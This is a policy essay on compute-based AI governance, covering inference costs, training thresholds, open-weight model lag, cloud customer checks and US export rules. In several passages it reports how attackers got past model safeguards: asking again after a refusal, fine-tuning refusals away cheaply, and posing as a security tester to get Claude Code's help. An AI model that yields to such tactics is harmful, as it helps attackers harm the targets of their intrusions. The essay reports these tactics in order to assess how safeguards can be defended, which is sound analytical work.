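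The philosopher Toby Ord argues, as recounted in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but each user has to pay for inference every time. If hard problems take a lot of thinking, solving them stays expensive. This would help limit misuse, because a criminal with access to a strong model would still need many chips to get its best work. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that the cost of inference falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so the expense doesn't last. Roodman and Bye's later estimate of a 13-fold annual fall supports his reply. A task that costs $100,000 in inference today would cost about $600 in two years at that rate, or about $4,500 at the slower rate they find for older levels of performance.

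So controls on running models can limit uses of inference that training thresholds can't, but for any particular task they will probably matter less within a few years. Developers can also use inference to stay under a training threshold. A company can stop its training run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and recover some of the lost capability by having the model think longer. This has limited value, because a competitor with a larger model can use longer thinking too.

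### A crude filter, and what it misses

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made a prominent case against compute thresholds in 2024, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) sets out for policymakers. She argued that training compute doesn't determine capability, because better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without more of it. Capability doesn't determine risk either, because the harm a model does also depends on what was in its training data, where people use it and what safeguards it has. A threshold might therefore burden harmless large models, miss dangerous small ones and tempt developers to game the number. Cohere develops models itself, so it has a stake in where regulators draw the line.

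Cohere's comparison of Llama-3 8B with Falcon 180B is weaker evidence than it looks, because thresholds are set in compute rather than parameters. Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text would use about as much compute as the larger one. Cohere also thought existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. That was already doubtful for the European threshold in July 2024, when one available model had officially crossed it and outside estimates put GPT-4 and others above it, as Heim and Koessler report. The largest training runs have since probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP as well.

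Heim and Koessler accept most of the general argument. They describe a chain in which compute predicts a model's error rate on its training task, the error rate predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk. Every link is imperfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with evaluations then used to determine what precautions those models need. A crude measure is good enough for this if it is easy to obtain and available early. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A regulator can learn more about risk from evaluations, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet, and companies can choose tests that make their models look good.

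This is a good answer to the complaint about harmless large models, because the regulator can drop the extra duties once they pass evaluation. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter never sends to an evaluator. Those are the models that matter if the aim is to stop misuse, and the arithmetic above implies that there will be more of them every year. Hooker's argument still holds for them, though falling compute needs support it better than Cohere's examples do.

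Regulators could keep lowering the threshold to compensate, but Heim and Koessler point out that this would cover more and more small developers. At the rental prices they assumed in 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute cost $70 million. If the compute needed for a capability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A training run of that size would cost $700,000 at the same prices, and less with newer chips. Many ordinary companies and some university groups could afford it, and a regulator would have to examine them all to find the few whose models were dangerous.

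If the aim is to watch the largest developers, missing a small model matters much less, and Heim and Koessler's reply holds up well. Because of the performance effect, a developer trying to get ahead of everyone else will normally use a great deal of compute. The threshold should therefore rise rather than fall, so that regulators can concentrate on the few leading companies. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ and keeps pace would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years. That is 2,500 times the threshold needed by then to keep covering the original capability, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

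Monitoring the leading developers helps a little against misuse, because they usually discover a dangerous capability before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use that time to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A threshold can give governments warning if the law also makes companies evaluate their models and share what they find. It can't give them more time, though, because it leaves other developers free to train models with the same capability.

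A regulator could also identify the largest developers by revenue instead of training compute, as New York now does. Revenue is easy to check and doesn't become outdated when training methods improve. But a well-funded company that has sold nothing, or that keeps its best model for its own use, could have enormous compute and little revenue. New York would still count it as a frontier developer but wouldn't impose the duties reserved for large ones. Anyone who fears a private concentration of power should worry about such a company, and a compute threshold would be much more likely to catch it.

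## What can compute controls do once a model's weights are public?

Some companies publish their models' parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Rules based on a training-compute threshold place no duties on people who download these open-weight models, and the developers have little control over how people use them.

A developer that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers. It can search customers' requests for signs of misuse, block dangerous answers with a second model, ban accounts, and repair a safeguard when somebody finds a way around it. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, other people can run copies on their own machines, where the developer cannot apply these controls or delete the model.

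Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will at first decline them too. But whoever has the copy can fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on examples in which it complies. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 at 30% utilisation performs in under two hours. That is too little compute for regulators to detect with any plausible compute control.

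Often a user doesn't even need to do that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task. The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

In August 2026 another Chinese developer, Z.ai, said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay doesn't seem to have helped much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic,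 which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what AISI found with earlier open models.

### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open-weight or cheaper one. This lag limits how long closed developers' safeguards can keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available.

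In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the eight hardest normally take more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

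The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that came out seven months before it and was not among the best even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The network also had no active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting how they would do against a well-guarded company.

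Across both tests, AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Other measurements use broader indexes. Epoch AI has a general capability index and a cybersecurity index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the latest cybersecurity result in *The Epoch Brief*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

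| Source and subject | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models that fit on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

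Raschka's two figures, 64 and 93 days, both count from the day a closed model reached a score that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later matched. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after that, on 4 November, which is how long the capability stayed closed. The 93-day figure counts to 3 December instead. It measures how dated the best open model is, and it grows every day until a better open model appears.

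This accounts for some of the disagreement about hacking. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Those models were six to seven months old when Epoch AI published its figure in October, but GLM-5.3 had been public since August. Measured at GLM-5.3's release, the lag is roughly four to six months, which is close to AISI's result. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

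The measured lag also depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so models from several years shouldn't be judged with a single set. On an old test that the best models have nearly mastered, followers will seem to have caught up even if they are far behind on harder work. A follower can also gain a specific capability while its overall score is still lower. According to Fasano and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, in April 2026. GLM-5.3 could do this in August, though Mythos Preview still scores higher on Epoch AI's index. Measured by when each model could carry out this kind of work, the lag was about four months.

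It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure has fallen since 2025, while Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months to four. Both lags are short compared with the time it takes to pass legislation.

The estimate for gaming cards most needs an update. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, contains no later estimate.

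### Who can afford to run them?

Compute controls might still restrain people who can download a model but lack the hardware to run it. A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1.13 terabytes, which is too little to hold the model.

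The real requirement is higher because the released files store some of the parameters with more than 4 bits. A user's post on Hugging Face puts the files at about 1.56 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take twelve H200s, before counting the memory needed to process text. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but that is for serving many users efficiently, and an owner willing to wait longer for output could use fewer.

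A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes of memory when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. It fits comfortably on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes. To control such models through hardware, a government would have to control gaming computers.

So compute controls can somewhat limit the use of the largest open models, but they have practically no effect on small ones. For large models, the obstacle is memory rather than the amount of calculation. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so it needs about as much compute per token as the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The hypothetical intrusion with 1,000 calls of 45,000 tokens would take about a day of calculation on one H100, but one H100 doesn't have enough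 memory to hold the model.

Renting gets around this. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting two servers with eight H200s each costs about $1,150 a day in total. Paying someone who already runs the model is far cheaper. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input that the model has recently processed. If the intrusion uses 44 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, it costs $147 without the discount, or about $40 if the discount applies to nine tenths of the input.

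A hacker who pays a company to run an open model sends that company every request, so the company can watch for misuse and close the account, much as a developer that keeps its weights private can. Someone who wants both a very large model and privacy has to buy or rent a substantial machine. This is a real constraint on a lone criminal, but a small one for an intelligence service or a gang that has already made a few hundred thousand dollars.

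There is a little evidence about how hackers use AI. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks once they began using AI for routine work and for writing malicious software. The firm had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. Bloomberg reported this in August 2026, and NDTV reprinted the report as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

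This is weak support for relying on running costs. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights only on 27 July, and TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used. More importantly, the hackers preferred DeepSeek's models, which are cheap to run and have few safeguards, and used them to scout targets and write attack code. Cost may have determined their choice of model, but it didn't stop them from using AI. One group instead used a closed model, posing as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese company's network. Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail too, but the developer can respond when it finds out.

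Running the models also costs little. A full 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of compute, it identified the underlying flaw and built an attack that could steal files and passwords from anyone who visited a web page. The experiment succeeded against six recent Firefox releases. A $1,000 cost deters pranksters but very few attackers who expect to profit.

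The memory barrier will probably not last long either. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold all of Kimi K3. Small models are improving too. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 matched the best closed models of late April 2026. If gaming cards still trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, they will run models of that quality between late October 2026 and late April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from data more than a year old, and small models may do worse at long attacks than their scores imply. Still, the benefits of a rule aimed at people with very large servers would probably have to justify it within about a year of a model's release.

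### Copying what a closed model can do

Export controls act earlier, by limiting the chips available to the companies that train open models. Most of the leading companies are Chinese, and they have done well with modest amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold. The model scores 148 on Epoch AI's general index, while Grok 4, a closed American model from July 2025, scores 147. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels that estimate speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute.

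Better training methods explain part of this. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain another part. A developer sends the stronger model many problems, keeps the good answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model doesn't need to repeat all the trial and error through which the stronger model learned its skills.

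DeepSeek demonstrated the method openly in January 2025, when it used its large R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The trained model scored 62% on a test of PhD-level science, according to Epoch AI's figures, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, weakens export controls because it lets a developer benefit from compute it never had. For example, a developer could buy 10 billion tokens of answers at $25 per million for $250,000, without importing any chips. The developer of a closed model can try to identify such customers by their accounts and patterns of use, but they can spread their requests over many accounts. If the stronger model is open-weight, no one can refuse them access to it.

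On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

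The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. If the official is right, denying followers chips achieves less than denying them access to the best closed models. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first would then have lengthened the lag in a way no chip rule could. If the followers' own research matters more, restricting access would do less and chip controls would matter more.

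### What openness is good for

Releasing a model's weights weakens compute controls, but it also has benefits. AISI, which has no commercial interest in open models, lists several. Organisations can run an open model on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. They can also adapt the model to their own work, and they pay only for compute, which can save a lot of money. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

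The developer also cannot change or discontinue a model that someone has already downloaded. A company that builds a product on it therefore knows that it will behave the same way next year, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. But a dangerous release cannot be undone for the same reason, and no licence can remove that risk while keeping the benefit.

Some safety research also needs the weights, because researchers have to look inside a model or alter it to learn how it works. AISI's own transparency team does this work. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic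 in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Open models may also limit the power of the largest companies.

Hardly any of these benefits of openness require a model that can break into computers or help make a biological virus. Papadatos's position that the industry should keep dangerous capabilities out of open releases is therefore compatible with having many open models. This position is easier to apply in biology than in computing, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether one means to fix it or exploit it.

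### What developers can do before release

Nobody can recall a published model, so its developer has to assume that some future users will try to do serious harm with it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-resourced attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on computer security contests in which it could run code.

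The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was only slightly better at biology than other open models of the time. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The study compared the model with others available in mid-2025, so its conclusion is dated. Its method is still worth copying, because an ordinary safety test measures how a model behaves as released, which is nearly irrelevant once strangers can retrain it. But even a worst-case test can use only the techniques known at the time, and the weights will still be public when better ones appear.

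Another precaution is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This didn't weaken the models' other abilities. Its effect also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand.

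That fine-tuning takes only 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about half a day on one H100 at 30% utilisation. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can hinder an attacker with modest means, but it is much weaker evidence that filtering would hinder a state laboratory. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an agent that can search scientific papers might recover some of what the developer left out.

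A later result is more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering worked better on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed like an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less compute. If the same held for a dangerous subject, a filtered model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would perform on that subject like an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. But their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the result may not hold at that scale.

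Filtering and worst-case testing are voluntary for developers unless a law requires them above a training-compute threshold. Such a law would not cover Kimi K2.5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right. California and New York also cannot easily compel a company in Beijing to comply, even though people in both states can download its models.

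## Can cloud providers' customer checks stop misuse?

People who don't own enough chips for what they want to do have to rent them or pay a company that already runs a model. Customer checks rely on this. Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and some researchers want cloud providers to do much the same with compute.

### How the checks would work

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the government set a threshold for rented compute, high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and revise it as AI changes. Providers would verify the identity of any customer who exceeds the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. If there were a problem, the provider could refuse service or end it at any time. Egan and Heim count the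 ability to end service as an advantage over export controls, because a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) gives providers a wider role. They would keep AI systems secure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. Verification requires working out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. The paper argues that providers can largely do this with information they already have, without reading customers' code or data. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and constantly exchanging data, while the load on a chatbot varies with the time of day.

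The amount of compute a customer uses is the easier part for providers to check. At 40% utilisation, a customer who wants to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s, which is too many for any provider to overlook.

A hacker's job, however, doesn't stand out in such records. The hypothetical intrusion with 1,000 calls would cost about $75 on a rented server, at $3 per chip per hour. A threshold low enough to catch it would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 customers each rent one server and ten of them are criminals. If the provider's software flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else, it flags nine criminals and about 1,000 innocent customers. That accuracy is optimistic for software that uses only who is renting and how much.

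Identifying small customers might still help. If an attack is traced to a rented server, police can ask the provider who paid for it, and someone who expects this may not rent there. But this only works if the account is in the name of the person using it.

### Who rents out the chips, and who runs the model

A company that rents out chips sees who its customers are and how much compute they use. A company that runs a model for its customers also sees what they ask the model to do, so it can notice someone trying to hack a hospital even if the whole job costs only a few dollars.

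The US government's standard categories of cloud service roughly follow this difference, since a provider can see more when it manages more of the service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare machines and installs everything. With platform as a service, the provider also manages the software for building or running a model. With software as a service, the customer gets a finished product, such as a chatbot.

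Sometimes one company both offers the model and owns the chips, but model companies often rent their chips from a cloud company. The cloud company's customer is then the model company, so when it checks its customers it finds a legitimate business that spends a lot on chips, and it doesn't check the people who use the model.

Cloud providers could monitor what customers run on their chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that they generally say they don't, partly for privacy, although they have the technical ability. Requiring them to do so would give them some of the knowledge that model companies have about how customers use AI. It would also mean that a hospital or a newspaper could no longer rent a machine and expect its work to stay private, which is a lot of privacy to give up to catch jobs that a criminal could run on a gaming computer.

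### What US law requires

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be useful for malicious hacking. The reporting duty came from the now-revoked executive order of 2023. The identity duty came from an older order but doesn't seem to have taken effect either. In May 2026 Tan still called the cloud "a largely unregulated channel". A month later two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would add little if a compulsory system were already in force.

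Since then, US policy has focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of them. Both arrangements were legal. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s in 2026, which would increase China's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%.

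They could do this because the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had said in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network isn't an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes.

Congress has considered changing that. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) on 12 January 2026. Two senators from each party had introduced a companion bill, *S. 3519* (2025), the month before, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. At the end of July the Senate had still not voted, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested that Congress might attach the measure to the annual defence bill. The act would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to controlled items, but it wouldn't restrict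 anyone until BIS wrote the rules.

The two versions cover different kinds of cloud service. The Senate's covers only infrastructure. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, because a company that can't rent infrastructure could train the same model on one. The House's version appears to cover software services as well, so it could let BIS decide who abroad may use an American AI model. That would address misuse more directly than any control on chips, but it would also give officials great discretion.

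BIS issued its own rule without waiting for the act, and it has been in force since 19 November 2026. The rule regulates the chips rather than their rental, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant if it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

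A data centre can't avoid the rule by buying chips for local customers and later renting them to a Chinese company, because that change of use also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States that file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

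The rule makes customer checks necessary in practice. A supplier is liable for what it knows, and US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. They will sometimes also have to find out what the chips are used for, because recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, but the same chips can train a language model. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore needs some of the verification that *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed. An earlier rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), already made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some licences to export chips to China.

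According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology. It isn't aimed at criminals, and a fraud gang in London or Lagos can rent as many chips as it can pay for without coming under it. The rule probably doesn't cover data centres in the United States either. Tan points out that selling chips to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, so Chinese companies might rent there instead.

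Restricting access also makes it harder to gather intelligence. While Chinese companies rent American compute, US agencies have a chance of learning what they are doing with it, and Tan thinks Congress should weigh this before cutting off access. The same argument partly applies to criminals. A provider that quietly reports a suspicious customer may learn more than one that turns the customer away, if somebody acts on the report in time.

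### What fits below 12 million TPP

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP, and the threshold is about 758 H100s. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, counts for about 36,000 TPP, so the threshold is about 333 B200s. Tencent's 15,000 chips are 45 times the threshold and INF Tech's are roughly seven times it, so the rule covers the deals that prompted it.

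A company can still do a lot with the compute that remains. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days (3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds). If it instead runs a model with 40 billion active parameters at 10% utilisation, it generates about 940,000 tokens per second (7.5 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰)). That is about 80 billion tokens a day, as many as 800 of AISI's full attack runs on its simulated network would use.

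The table shows how long such a cluster would take to do several jobs from earlier examples, assuming 40% utilisation for training and 10% for inference. It compares only amounts of compute. A real intrusion takes longer than two minutes because each step has to wait for the one before.

| Job | FLOP | Time on a cluster at the line |
|---|---|---|
| Puri's largest propaganda campaign | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 8 seconds |
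| Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6 seconds |
| Hypothetical intrusion with 1,000 calls | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 2 minutes |
| Training a billion-parameter model on genetic sequences | 6 × 10²¹ | 5.6 hours |
| Training Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| Reaching the European Union's threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Reaching California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

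The line is reasonably well placed for its actual purpose. It leaves Chinese companies room for ordinary commercial work, while a company that wanted to compete at the frontier from a single data centre would have to wait a decade. It is less effective against companies that follow behind the frontier. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, by January 2027 such a data centre will be able to train an equally good model in about three weeks.

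The rule would do very little to prevent misuse, even if BIS extended it to every customer in the world. Everything in the first four rows falls far below the threshold, and only very large uses would exceed it. The hypothetical surveillance system with 7,000 H100s is at nine times the threshold, and a fleet of a million agents is at about 130 times. A gang could run about 7,600 agents and stay below it.

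### An attacker who rented no chips

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had set up an AI agent to seek out and attack targets without supervision. The case is a good test of customer checks because it is unusually clear which companies' services the hacker used and what each company did.

The attacker ran the agent on a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own hosted service. A customer check by whoever supplies DeepSeek's chips would have identified DeepSeek, a well-known company with a good reason to use a lot of compute, rather than the attacker. The November rule wouldn't have helped either, because it covers compute that companies obtain, and the attacker was one person paying for a model's outputs.

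The attacker also tried Western models, through an intermediary that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. Although the intermediary made the customer hard to identify, OpenAI could stop the attacker from using its model because it saw the requests.

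This protected OpenAI's model from abuse, but it didn't end the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the controls on Western services probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek, whose safeguards were minimal. DeepSeek received every request and could have closed the account. That might not have stopped the attacker, who had already configured models from four other Chinese developers. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so another host could have run the same model. Checks by model companies can therefore push an attacker towards weaker models, but the protection they give is limited by the most permissive company.

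The attacker went after more than 460 targets during the campaign, and the AI agent didn't fully break into any of them. The confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work, so even perfect control over AI services would not have prevented it. That work included stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

The agent's failure is little reassurance. According to Unit 42, the agent failed because of how the targets happened to be set up, and less careful targets would have been vulnerable. The attacker had also deleted a list of further targets, so the real damage may be larger. Unit 42 learned of the operation only because the agent accidentally made the attacker's files public. More careful attackers are harder to find and may well be more successful.

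### What a model company can see

A single case from one security firm can't show how well model companies do in general. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, propaganda and fraud.

A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. The sites looked independent, but the agency took whichever political side its clients paid for. Anthropic traced the sites to a single account, removed that account, and found that most of the articles had attracted hardly any readers. A company renting out chips would have had no reason to notice, since writing 9,000 articles takes very little compute. A social media company would normally have seen the articles only once they were circulating.

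Other operations did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. A Russian espionage group used Claude throughout its work and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Another group targeted about fifty organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases, but a ban doesn't recover stolen data, and the operators can open new accounts or switch to another model.

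The report can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because it describes only the cases that Anthropic found and considered most notable. Encouragingly, apart from a case of distillation, none of the reported misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stricter safeguards on those models may be the reason, but it may also be that fewer people had access or that Anthropic missed some cases.

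### Stolen accounts and resold access

A customer check establishes who opened an account, which doesn't help if someone else is using it. AI companies identify paying customers by an API key, a code that a customer's software sends with each request. Customers often accidentally expose their keys in published code or apps, and criminals collect them.

According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners. The attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and later published a searchable collection of personal data about people linked to a political movement. Members of the group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

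According to Anthropic, a thief who steals a key can sell it, use compute that someone else pays for, and avoid detection because the activity appears under the victim's name. The verified identity that the provider has on file then leads investigators to the victim. Stricter checks on new accounts would also make existing accounts more valuable to steal.

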